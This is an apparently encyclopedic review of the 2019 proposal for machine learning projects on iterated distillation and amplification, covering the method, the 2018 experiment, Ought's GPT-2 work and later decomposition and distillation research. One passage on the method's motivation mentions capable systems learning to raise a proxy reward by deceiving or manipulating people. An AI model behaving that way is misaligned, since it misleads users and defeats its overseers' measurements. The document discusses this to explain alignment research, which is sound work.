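# The 2019 machine learning projects for iterated distillation and amplification, and what became of them

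## Iterated distillation and amplification, and what the 2019 document proposed

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019), by Owain Evans, William Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller, explains a method of training machine learning models and outlines three projects to test it. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor score well enough for ordinary training. The model breaks harder problems into ones it can already solve, learns from the answers it produces this way, and then repeats the process on still harder problems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came up with the method and worked on it at OpenAI.

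The document is dated 3 July 2019. It lists Evans at the University of Oxford, Saunders at the University of Toronto and Stuhlmüller at Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that studied how to divide open-ended thinking among many people or models. They wrote that they were "not (as of June 2019) working on these projects" and were interested in collaboration. Anyone who took up a project would still have had to settle much of the experimental design.

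The work was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed the grant, $225,000 to Evans at Oxford, as one of ten funded with Elon Musk's money. The grant's abstract, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), presents IDA as a possible answer to the worry that, under other training methods, a system may drift out of line with human interests once it becomes more capable than the person overseeing it. In IDA the overseer is a person who can call on the previous version of the system for help, and the hope is that the two together will always be more capable than the version in training. The applicants thought a direct test was not yet possible. They planned mainly to run amplification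 with people standing in for the AI, with a smaller effort to automate parts of it using machine learning. The 2019 document belongs to that smaller effort.

The document had closer ties to Ought than the affiliations suggest. Ought (2018) reported that it was not actively working on machine learning projects but had begun collaborating with Saunders, a visiting student, on machine learning for amplification. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), Saunders joined as a research intern in May 2019 and led the group's machine learning projects from then on. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a research post at Ought starting in 2019, held alongside one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. So all three authors worked for Ought at some point that year. Ought ran machine learning experiments on decomposition in 2019, but its update describes them separately from the three proposals,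 which it offers to other researchers.

It is a little unclear which institution the document belongs to. Evans's CV lists it as "Technical report, 2019", with no institution, but on his website he calls it a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI's *Archived Papers*, which is supposed to be a complete archive of the numbered series, has only one report for 2019, a different one by Eric Drexler.

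### How the method works

Most training needs either examples with the answers attached, as in supervised learning, or a reward for doing well, as in reinforcement learning. Evans and colleagues consider tasks where the aim is to outperform people or to solve instances too hard for them, and where nobody can supply enough demonstrations or frequent enough rewards. People can still solve the easy instances, and they understand the task well enough to see how to break a hard one into parts.

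Suppose the tasks fall into classes T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each harder for people than the one before. The training data consist of solutions to tasks in T₀, plus demonstrations in which people split a task from a class Tₙ into finitely many tasks from Tₙ₋₁ (decomposition) and combine the answers (aggregation). A model M first learns to reproduce the T₀ answers, then learns to imitate the demonstrations. The T₀ tasks are like the base case of a recursive algorithm, which it can answer directly, and the demonstrations are like the recursive step, which reduces a larger problem to smaller ones. A single model can do all three jobs because answering, decomposing and aggregating each turn one sequence of symbols into another.

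From there two steps alternate.

- *Amplification.* M takes a task in T₁, decomposes it into T₀ tasks, answers each of those with a separate call, and aggregates the results.
- *Distillation.* M trains, by supervised learning, to give the same answer to the T₁ task in a single call.

Once M can do T₁ tasks directly, it can solve T₂ tasks by amplification, train on those answers, and repeat the process for each higher class. Nobody supplies answers to tasks above T₀. If every round of training worked perfectly, M would eventually solve any task in any class with one call. Evans and colleagues don't expect training to work perfectly, and they note that in practice the stages would overlap, with M still learning to decompose tasks while it learns to answer harder ones directly.

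Their toy example is long multiplication. M can already add. Its base case covers single-digit products and multiplication by 10, and its recursive step is the ordinary rule for multiplying out a sum. Given 384 × 19, it splits 384 into 300 and 84, then splits each of the resulting products again:

```
384 × 19 = 7,296
├── 300 × 19 = 5,700
│   ├── 300 × 10 = 3,000
│   └── 300 × 9  = 2,700
└── 84 × 19 = 1,596
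    ├── 80 × 19 = 1,520
    └── 4 × 19  = 76
```

Only 300 × 10 is a base case here. The other three products need further splitting. For instance, 4 × 19 becomes 4 × 10 and 4 × 9, and 300 × 9 becomes 3 × 9 followed by two multiplications by 10. Solving the whole problem this way takes nine base-case multiplications, plus the calls that split problems and add up results. For larger problems, the number of calls can grow exponentially. IDA avoids building the full tree of calls. Once M has learned to answer 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in one call each, it can find 384 × 19 with those two calls and an addition, then train on the total.

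The example also shows how IDA can fail. A small neural network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call, even when it trains on millions of correct products. IDA makes this harder because the network trains on its own answers, including the wrong ones. In general, no model of any size can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one call, so in such cases distillation can at best produce a good approximation.

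### Can people split every task?

IDA depends on people being able to break any task in Tₙ into tasks in Tₙ₋₁, which Evans and colleagues call a strong assumption. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, illustrated it with computer security. A person who couldn't secure a large network alone might still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those could interact. The same person could judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The example covers the top and bottom of the task tree, but it doesn't show how to split the tasks at the levels between them, which IDA also requires.

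Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, made a weaker assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. If ten copies together do 10% better, the model still has something to learn from. They thought this likely because human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a model trained only to answer its current question would not have. The copies can also work one after another, so the task need not be one that people could do in parallel. However, colleagues in an organization talk to each other and remember last month's work, while each copy answers its subquestion independently. A small gain in each round also does not guarantee that the gains continue up to the tasks people care about. Christiano and colleagues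 left a convincing demonstration to future work.

### The difference from AlphaZero and expert iteration

IDA closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network can pick a move quickly. A search procedure calls the network many times to look ahead from the current position, which finds better moves than the network would alone. The network is then trained to imitate what the search found, which makes the next search stronger. The general name for this method is expert iteration. The search corresponds to amplification in IDA, and the imitation corresponds to distillation.

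AlphaZero has an external score, which IDA lacks. The rules of chess determine who won, regardless of how the network or the search evaluated the position. In IDA, Christiano and colleagues wrote, the definition of the task is "only implicit in the decomposition and recomposition strategy". OpenAI made the same distinction when it described expert iteration as reinforcing a training signal that already exists, and amplification as building one from scratch.

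Christiano and colleagues saw the lack of an outside score as IDA's appeal. When the real goal is hard to measure, developers tend to reward a stand-in for it, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a capable system may learn to raise the stand-in by deceiving or manipulating people. IDA needs no stand-in. In their example of comparing two designs for a transit system, a person combining the sub-answers must weigh costs against benefits and decide which risks are acceptable, and the model is supposed to learn those value judgments along with its competence. But the lack of a score also removes a source of correction. A chess program that searches badly loses games, and its training reflects those losses. If people habitually leave out some consideration when they split up a question, a model trained by IDA learns to leave it out too, and there is no outside result to reveal the omission.

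### The 2018 experiment

When Evans and colleagues wrote, only one paper, by Christiano and colleagues, had implemented IDA. It used an expert, H, who decomposed questions, and a model, X, which learned to answer them. Four processes ran at once. In the first, H took a question, put a series of subquestions to X, and gave a final answer, while the system recorded every decision. In the second, another model, H′, learned from these records to imitate H. In the third, H′ answered new questions in the same way, with X answering the subquestions. In the fourth, X trained on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. Using H′ meant that the expert did not have to work through every training example.

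In the experiment, however, a hard-coded program rather than a human expert played H on five algorithmic tasks. The tasks grew from size 8 to 64 as X improved. The program could also make a few primitive queries about each problem, such as whether two points in a network are connected, and always received a correct answer immediately.

| Task | What X has to find | How the program splits it (simplified) | Calls to the program |
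|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an element ends up after k applications of a shuffle σ | σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one more σ if the power is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to the connected group that contains x | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
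| Shortest path | The distance from x to y in a network | Find the first step z on the path, then add 1 to the distance from z to y | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

X reached roughly the same accuracy as a model trained by supervised learning on the true answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps. Matching that model was the goal, since X never saw a true answer to a whole problem. Christiano and colleagues wrote that X needed tens of thousands of decomposition examples, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labeled examples. The figure for X is too high for permutation powering and sequential assignments, which needed only a few thousand. The number of decomposition examples would matter most where people have to supply them. Christiano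 and colleagues expected IDA to need far more examples in that case, because imitating a person is harder than imitating a short program.

The system needed fewer examples but about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training answer, it called both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times. It then trained on that answer about 10 times before discarding it, so producing the data took about as much computation as learning from them.

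Accuracy fell a little at each level of the tree. The amplified system answers a question correctly only if X gets several easier ones right, and X, which is trained to imitate the amplified system, is slightly less accurate than it. If two sub-answers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time. In these tasks, training kept the drop in accuracy small enough for X to keep improving.

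Christiano and colleagues listed four simplifications. The most serious was replacing the human with a program. They acknowledged that the experiments therefore provided no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. They also chose problems whose answers a computer can work out, which made grading easy, but IDA is meant for the opposite situation. Third, X learned by copying the amplified system's answers, whereas in many important applications they expected to derive a reward from that system and train X to maximize it. (Richard Möhn later took an interest in this variant. In *Farlamp documentation*, he gives a name to the 2018 system adapted to reinforcement learning, and thanks Christiano for funding and Saunders for his version of the code.) Finally, the training questions already covered every subquestion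 that would come up. For a realistic task, someone would have to construct that set of questions, and X would get no practice on any subquestion they left out.

### The three projects

Project 1 applies IDA to math problems, mostly high-school problems written in a mix of English and mathematical notation. Project 2 trains a model on execution traces, which record the steps and procedure calls a program makes as it runs. Project 3 concerns adaptive computation, specifically when a model should rely on its fast distilled answer and when the slower amplified answer is worth the extra computation.

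Evans and colleagues wanted the projects to go beyond the 2018 paper in several ways. In that paper, Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, and each model split a problem into smaller problems of much the same kind, such as a long path into shorter ones. In the new projects, one model would learn many kinds of decomposition. For example, it might split a calculus question into some algebra and some arithmetic.

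They were also to test generalization outside the training range. The 2018 test problems were no larger than the ones X had trained on, so good scores couldn't show whether decomposition helps with problems larger than any the model has seen. The first two projects could borrow suitable tests from existing research on mathematics and program traces.

The other change was to keep using amplification after training. In 2018 the tree served only to train X, and the measure of success was how well X did in a single call. Evans and colleagues added the goal of better answers at test time, with the trained model decomposing a hard problem and calling itself many times, much as AlphaZero keeps searching during a match. Any improvement would be easy to interpret, because it could be measured against the same model's single-call answers.

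The 2019 document mostly left the use of human experts for later. For the mathematics project, it suggested starting with decompositions generated by an algorithm and moving to human ones afterward. It described the ultimate goal of IDA as solving problems that no other approach can solve, and the three projects as at most a first step toward that goal. One way to reach it was to distill trees too large for anyone to expand in full. The other was to learn decompositions from people in areas such as common-sense reasoning, where nobody knows how to write the algorithm down.

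## Learning to break problems down: the school mathematics project

A program can split some problems by a fixed rule, without learning anything. For example, multiplying out a sum always gives smaller products. Decomposition is learned when a model is trained on examples of good splits and then proposes the sub-problems itself. In the 2018 experiment, a short program generated those examples, so somebody already knew how to split every problem. No such program is needed when people supply the examples, but the model then has to learn how they split problems, even where they couldn't state a rule. Project 1 was meant to lead up to this case.

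### What Project 1 proposed

Evans and colleagues considered four kinds of mathematics: theorem proving in a formal language, high-school algebra, word problems like those in American graduate admissions tests, and competition or university-level problems. Many formal problems have a natural split into a search through possible steps, much as a chess program searches through moves. High-school problems mix English with notation and often have no obvious split. The project focused on them because this makes them more like problems in science, philosophy or everyday reasoning.

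The document's example defines two functions, g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and asks for the derivative of f at x = 1. It has three sub-problems:

1. Write f as a polynomial. Substituting g gives x(x − 2) + 3x³, so f(x) = 3x³ + x² − 2x.
2. Differentiate f. The result is f′(x) = 9x² + 2x − 2.
3. Compute f′(1). The answer is 9 + 2 − 2 = 9.

A model can answer each of these without seeing the whole question. For example, differentiating the polynomial doesn't require the definition of g. The first sub-problem could also be split further, into substituting g and expanding the result. But the second question can't be written until the first has been answered, and an early error carries through to the end. If the polynomial had +2x instead of −2x, the final answer would be 13 even if the other two steps were done correctly.

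The project would use a dataset that Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind had introduced earlier that year in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. They wrote a program that generates school mathematics questions with answers, including two million training questions of each type. The question types were initially based on a national curriculum for pupils up to age 16, excluding geometry, and cover subjects such as arithmetic, algebra, probability and differentiation. The program often combines types so that the answer to one part is used in the next. In one question, j = −5 − 28 and the model must determine whether j/6 × (−14) is a composite number. It is, because j is −33 and the expression equals 77, or 7 × 11. A model gets credit only if its answer matches the correct one character for character.

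Some tests stay within the range of the training questions, while others go beyond it, with larger numbers, longer lists of numbers or more functions chained together. The best model that Saxton's group trained was a Transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, with 30 million parameters. It answered 76% of questions correctly within the training range and 50% beyond it.

The Transformer's mistakes suggest why breaking problems down might help. It scored 90% or more on questions that only add and subtract, and on questions that only multiply and divide, but about 50% on questions that mix all four operations with brackets. Saxton and colleagues suspected that the simpler questions allow shortcuts, while brackets require working out intermediate values. Their models also failed completely at adding more numbers than they had seen in training. On 40 questions from real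 exams for British 16-year-olds, the Transformer got 14 right, roughly an E grade.

Evans and colleagues thought amplification was particularly promising for the tests that went beyond the training range. A model that can work out one bracket first, or split a long sum into two shorter ones, never has to answer an unfamiliar kind of question in a single call. They also proposed training on a small number of labeled answers and trying to match the baseline, which was trained on millions.

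Someone first had to produce the splits. The program had built many questions by joining simpler ones, so one option was to reverse that process, but the resulting pieces might not be the right size for training. Human experts could supply splits instead, and that approach would carry over to other subjects. But the way people usually solve problems is probably not the most useful one to imitate, so researchers would have to find out which kinds of split help, then train the experts to produce them.

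Using a program also limits what the project can achieve. If the program already splits and solves the problems efficiently, a neural network is unlikely to beat it, and the experiment can only show how IDA behaves. Where the only known program is too slow for large problems, IDA might do better than existing methods by distilling the program's work into a faster network. However, nobody knew what such a program would look like for advanced mathematics written in ordinary language.

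The simplest baseline was a model trained directly on questions and answers, like the Transformer above. A more demanding baseline would train on the same splits as IDA but write out the split and the answer together. Comparing it with IDA would help separate the benefit of seeing good splits from the benefit of solving the parts in separate calls. The document also suggested a model that translates each question into input for SymPy, a computer algebra program, which would then do the mathematics.

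Evans and colleagues also wanted to know how well the amplified model would perform despite noisy training data and the network's own errors, and whether some ways of splitting problems are more robust to errors than others. They also asked which sub-problems a model should be trained on, and in what proportions, a choice that the 2018 experiment had avoided.

### Ought's experiments with GPT-2

The closest work to Project 1 at the time was a set of experiments with OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which Saunders led at Ought in 2019. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, noted that Ought worked mainly on experiments with people. Ought ran the GPT-2 experiments to make sure that its work with people didn't drift too far from what machine learning would later need, and to estimate when models could take over the participants' work.

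One experiment used Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that each require several facts, such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" GPT-2 split each question into subquestions, and the system looked these up on Google and combined the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. That figure covers the whole process, so a wrong answer could come from a bad split, a bad search result or a mistake in combining the results.

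The other experiment came closer to learning from human examples. Ought collected estimation questions, along with human demonstrations of how to split them into simpler ones. For example, the number of cells in an adult frog of a certain tiny species can be estimated by finding the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then dividing. GPT-2 could learn to split questions only after Ought put the data into a rigid format, with separate lines for the question, a formal restatement, the two quantities and the formula that combines them. Even then, its predictions matched the human steps only 15% of the time on questions held back from training. Matching is a strict measure, since two people could split the same question differently and both be right.

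Ought also studied how much data such training would take. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues had found that to halve a model's prediction error, or loss, you have to multiply the training data by a constant that depends on the task. Ought reproduced this with Transformers on small decomposition tasks, including math word problems, and used early estimates of the constant to choose the format for the estimation questions. The word problems were where the work touched on mathematics, but the aim was to predict data needs, and the update gives no accuracy figures for them.

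GPT-2 learned to imitate splits in a single round of training and never trained on its own answers, so none of this was IDA. In the web experiment the sub-answers came from Google, whereas Project 1 would have had the model answer its own subquestions. The estimation experiment measured agreement with people's steps, and the data study measured loss. Ought called the two sets of question-splitting results "initial (weak) evidence" that training general-purpose language models to decompose might be promising. It wanted to look next at questions where the right split depends on knowledge the model gained in its original training.

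### Later systems that train on smaller problems

Topic searches of research papers find no report of anyone carrying out Project 1 as specified. Such searches would miss an attempt that was unpublished or described in other terms, and they don't trace citations of the 2019 document.

School problems have since become too easy to be a useful test. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small open model with 4 billion parameters solved 62.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, before any training in splitting problems. If a small model can solve that many contest problems in one call, amplification has little to add on ordinary school questions.

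Several systems from 2025 and 2026 train on smaller or easier mathematics problems. None of them was designed to test IDA, and none learns from human examples how to break problems down. All of them also use an outside check on whether an answer or proof is right, and IDA would have to work without one.

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) generated easier variants of hard integrals and trained a model on them. Training on about 5,000 variants of 10 integrals raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 100 other integrals from 1% to 82%. (It started so low because they had picked problems the model couldn't solve.) Training on the 10 originals alone never raised accuracy above 3%. A program supplied the reward by checking each answer numerically at several points. Early versions of the program could wrongly accept trivial outputs, such as the integral sign itself, and needed extra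 filters.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way rose from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. It reached 90% after further training on variants of the questions it had missed. That last score is generous, because a question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point during the extra training.

The paper calls this "recursive problem decomposition", but the variants aren't parts of the original problem, and the method doesn't combine their answers. The variants also aren't always easier. In one of the paper's examples, the original integrand is (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), which simplifies to 1/(x² + 1) and has a textbook answer. The first "easier" variant, x²/(x⁴ + 1), is much harder to integrate.

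*VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the rules of calculus to break hard derivatives into easier ones for training. For example, differentiating sin(cos(x²)) with the chain rule requires the derivative of cos(x²), which appears as a factor in the answer. Breaking down 50 hard derivatives this way gave 847 training problems, and SymPy checked the model's answers. Training on these problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 57.0% to 79.6%. Training on arbitrary easier derivatives raised it only to 60.2%, which suggests that easier problems help more when they are parts of the harder ones.

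At the hardest level, accuracy rose from 32% to 68%, but that level had only 20 test problems. A single run could only score a multiple of 5%, so neither figure can be the score of a single run. The model also never had to split problems itself, because the rules did so in advance. Qasim and colleagues report that 21.6% of model-written easier problems fail at least one of their tests for a valid split. Simonds and Yoshiyama's method never needed the easier problems to be parts of the harder ones, so this is a weaker criticism of it than it sounds.

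The clearest case of amplification comes from the formal mathematics that Project 1 had set aside. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A large general-purpose model sketched each proof as a series of smaller claims. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove the claims one at a time, using the earlier ones as premises. For hundreds of theorems that the smaller model could prove only in pieces, the researchers joined the pieces into complete proofs, added the large model's reasoning, and trained a new model on the results.

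That is close to amplification followed by distillation, except that the trained model, with 671 billion parameters, was far larger than the one that proved the pieces. It was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded proofs that Lean accepted. It proved 82.4% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly school and competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. It proved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate contest. These scores reflect the model's size and the reinforcement learning as well as the splitting.

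*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests the closest design for problems in ordinary language. The researchers trained one model to write sub-questions, rewarding it when a second model could use them to reach the known answer. A solver then practiced on the original problems. When it mostly failed on a problem, it tried again with the sub-questions in view. The researchers trained it on the correct solutions from these attempts, with the sub-questions removed, so it learned to solve the problems without them.

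Across eight sets of problems, a 7-billion-parameter solver averaged 26.5% after this training, compared with 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 20.9% before either. For three other models, the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was about one percentage point. Chen's group also tried something similar to the baseline in which a model writes out the sub-questions and the answer together. They added sub-questions to the worked solutions used in supervised training, but this didn't help. The solver scored 17.7% with them and 18.3% without.

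The sub-questions are vague. In one problem, 28 students in a class of 50 do a mathematics program, 21 do science club and 6 do neither, and the task is to find how many do both. The two sub-questions are, roughly, how set theory might apply and how to set up equations between the groups. They hint at a method, but neither has an answer that another copy of the model could work out and pass back. A version trained with a different reward and no check on format instead wrote out the whole solution (44 students do at least one activity, and 28 + 21 − 44 = 5).

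Liang and colleagues trained a single model to write at least three sub-problems, solve them in order, and then answer the original question. The sub-problems have no known answers, so the reward for both writing and solving them depends on the final answer. Without the required minimum, the model stopped producing useful sub-problems and went back to solving the original problem directly. The table compares the model's average accuracy on four sets of competition problems with that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

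| Training | Step by step | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on only the hardest problems, with longer responses allowed | 49.9% | 51.3% |

Before training, splitting problems made the model slightly worse, so general ability alone had not given it the skill. The 8.6-point lead in the second row overstates the benefit, because step-by-step accuracy fell during training. When the researchers trained on only the hardest problems and allowed longer responses, both methods did better and the lead shrank to 1.4 points.

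Just 42.6% of the responses from the model trained on only the hardest problems explicitly worked through the sub-problems one by one. When Liang and colleagues rewarded only responses that did this, the share rose to 92.1%, but accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. The sub-problems seem to have worked partly as hints here too, unlike in the derivative example, where the final answer depends on solving each part. For formal proofs, however, Ren and colleagues found that penalizing their prover for dropping the smaller claims it had planned made it more accurate, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

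## Compressing many steps into one call, and when to fall back on them

Once a model can solve a problem in pieces, IDA trains it to give the answer in one call, with some loss of accuracy. Project 2 was about how much accuracy is lost on long computations, and Project 3 was about when a model should work through the steps instead.

### Learning from execution traces

Computer programs provide ready examples of how to break problems into smaller ones. A sorting program may split a list in two, call itself on each half and merge the results, and all of these calls end in the basic operations of the programming language. Project 2 would train a model on execution traces, which record these calls, so nobody would have to demonstrate how to split a problem.

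The idea comes from neural programmer-interpreters, which Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2015. Evans and colleagues describe the network as learning which procedures call which, as well as the algorithm's inputs and outputs. One network learned to run programs for addition, sorting and rotating three-dimensional models. Jonathon Cai and colleagues then let a procedure call itself, which keeps each call short however large the input is. Their network made no errors on larger inputs, though the tasks were simple. A related system by Chengtao Li and colleagues could add 500-digit numbers but not 1,000-digit ones.

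Evans and colleagues saw two ways to build on this. One was to distill programs, either by compressing an elaborate computation into one call or by combining slow, exact steps with distilled shortcuts. The other was to reproduce the earlier results with a model that could also learn from people's decompositions in ordinary language. The earlier networks had built-in operations for handling data, but nobody can list in advance the basic operations behind a person's reasoning, so the model would ideally learn those from examples too.

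"Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification" suggests that pure functional programs, in which a procedure's result depends only on its inputs, would suit IDA best. The answer to a sub-question in IDA likewise depends only on what the sub-question contains.

Imitating a program step by step adds a lot of overhead, so here too they didn't expect the network to outperform the original. They also expected distillation to be hard, because a network that compresses a complicated algorithm will probably make approximation errors, usually larger ones on inputs unlike its training data. These errors matter both during training and at test time.

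*CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model that Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained on traces at a much larger scale. The team ran over 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables as each line executed. The model learned to predict these values from the code. For example, after the lines `x = 3` and `y = x * 2`, it should predict that y is 6.

The team also traced the tests of real software projects. When one function called another, they sometimes included the inner function's steps in the outer trace and sometimes made them a separate example. In the second case, the model has to predict the result of the call without going through its steps, much as a distilled model would.

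Code World Model scored 94.3% on a test of predicting the output of short programs. It also fixed 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, when it could generate several solutions and submit one. Neither score shows how much the traces helped, because the training data also included 3 million records of AI agents working on software. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, cites ablation studies as evidence that such data improve performance. These studies compare versions of a model trained with and without some component.

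This is more a test of learning from traces than of compressing them, because the model mostly learns to write the steps out, and a real Python interpreter supplies the correct values. But the team plans a "neural debugger" that could jump to a later line in constant time, which would be much closer to distilling programs.

### Multiplication without the steps

The 2019 document's warning about multiplication concerned a small, simple network trained only on questions and answers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) got a small language model much further by changing the training.

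They first trained GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to write out the steps of long multiplication before giving the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. They then gradually removed the steps from the training examples, starting from the beginning, until only the question and answer remained. The table gives the share of answers that were completely correct.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
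|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 99% |

On 9-digit numbers, the compressed model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out its steps. On 11-digit numbers, it could no longer skip all of the steps, but a version that skipped only some of them still got over 70% right and was four times as fast as writing them all out.

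Compression lowered accuracy more on word problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 68% with written steps, 51% once it no longer wrote them, and 38% when trained on answers alone.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked at why training on answers alone fails. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. To find digit k of the product, add up the products of all digit pairs whose positions sum to k, then add the carry from the previous position:

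ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

The digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry rₖ is ĉₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 84 × 19:

- The last digit comes from 4 × 9 = 36, so write 6 and carry 3.
- The next comes from 8 × 9 + 4 × 1 + 3 = 79, so write 9 and carry 7.
- The next comes from 8 × 1 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1, which gives 1,596.

In longer problems, the middle digits depend on many of these products at once. Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer Transformer on answers to 4-digit problems. It learned the digits at both ends but not the middle ones, and got fewer than 1% of whole answers right. When they trained the same network with steps that they gradually removed, it got 100% right. It had learned to store products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text and retrieve them later, so something like the tree of sub-problems had formed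 inside the network.

They also trained a version without written steps, but with the added task of predicting the running total ĉₖ at each position. It reached 99%, so the small network was capable of the whole procedure but had not learned it from answers alone.

IDA's distillation step, as described in the 2019 document, also trains on questions and answers alone. Amplification already produces the intermediate results, so a researcher could include them in the training examples and gradually remove them. In both multiplication studies a program supplied correct steps or totals, so neither tested this with a model's own answers.

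Two points complicate the explanation. Deng and colleagues list a 2-billion-parameter model that got 95% of 4-digit problems and 90% of 5-digit problems right without writing out steps. This conflicts with Bai and colleagues' claim that scale doesn't help, which they base on the failure of a 12-layer network. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. With the digit products in a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But someone has to understand multiplication to choose that layout, and IDA is meant to help with problems for which nobody can write down an algorithm.

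### How errors build up

Even a small error rate can grow quickly when a model learns from its own answers. Suppose every problem splits into two, and the model gets 99% of base problems right. Suppose also that it always combines answers correctly, and that distillation copies the amplified answers exactly, mistakes included. After six levels, each answer depends on 2⁶ = 64 base problems. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%.

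The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the model copies every mistake. The most direct test of that assumption used code from the 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which they had released with a warning that it probably wouldn't run. Saunders and Richard Möhn, a software developer in Japan, got it working, and Möhn published the working version as *rmoehn/amplification*.

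Saunders added a new task, SAT, which is to determine whether any choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. He also added the option of using a Universal Transformer, which is relevant to Project 3 because it can vary how many processing steps it takes. The repository's notes contain no results for either addition.

Möhn added a way to deliberately introduce errors into the overseer's work. He wrote in *Announcing the Farlamp project* that he wanted to find out when amplification raises or lowers the rate of failure, and whether IDA needs a separate method for keeping answers reliable. In his first experiments, the overseer was the amplified system, and the model trained on its answers became more reliable than the overseer.

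This can happen when mistakes follow no pattern, because the model learns the rule behind the correct answers and does not reproduce some of the mistakes. In the illustration, splitting each problem in two roughly doubles the error rate, from 1% to 2%. If distillation then removed half the errors, the rate would return to about 1% at every level.

Möhn's test was far too small to show whether distillation usually does this well. He used a tiny model on easy versions of permutation powering, one of the 2018 tasks. A run of 4,000 training steps took about 25 minutes on an ordinary computer. Möhn found the distillation result encouraging, but mistakes in the experiments made some of his other results useless.

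Möhn's project ended before he could go much further. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn (2020) wrote that Christiano had funded nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two other funders then rejected his applications. He had planned to adapt the system to reinforcement learning and test overseer errors in that setting too, but his list of changes to the code doesn't include that step.

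*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in more depth, though without decomposition. In each round, the model answered problems slightly harder than those it had trained on, then trained on its own answers. With numbers written in reverse, a 14-million-parameter model went from 16-digit to 100-digit addition with almost no errors. Multiplication went badly unless wrong answers were filtered out. Starting from 5-digit numbers, the unfiltered model got only 13.7% of 6-digit problems right after seven rounds, even though it wrote out its steps.

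Lee and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the addition data. The model's accuracy held up until the errors passed a certain level, then collapsed. Errors like the model's own, such as missing digits near the end, reduced accuracy more than random numbers did. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5.

They found that the model did memorize its mistakes. When they retested it on problems it had answered wrongly, its accuracy fell further with each round. But it could still learn to add longer numbers correctly. The model copies individual wrong answers, but if there are few enough of them, it doesn't necessarily repeat the errors on new problems.

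Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, came closer to the full IDA process. They trained a 582-million-parameter model to add both fast, by giving the answer immediately, and slowly, by adding the last digits and leaving a problem one digit shorter. A program supplied examples of both methods for numbers of up to six digits.

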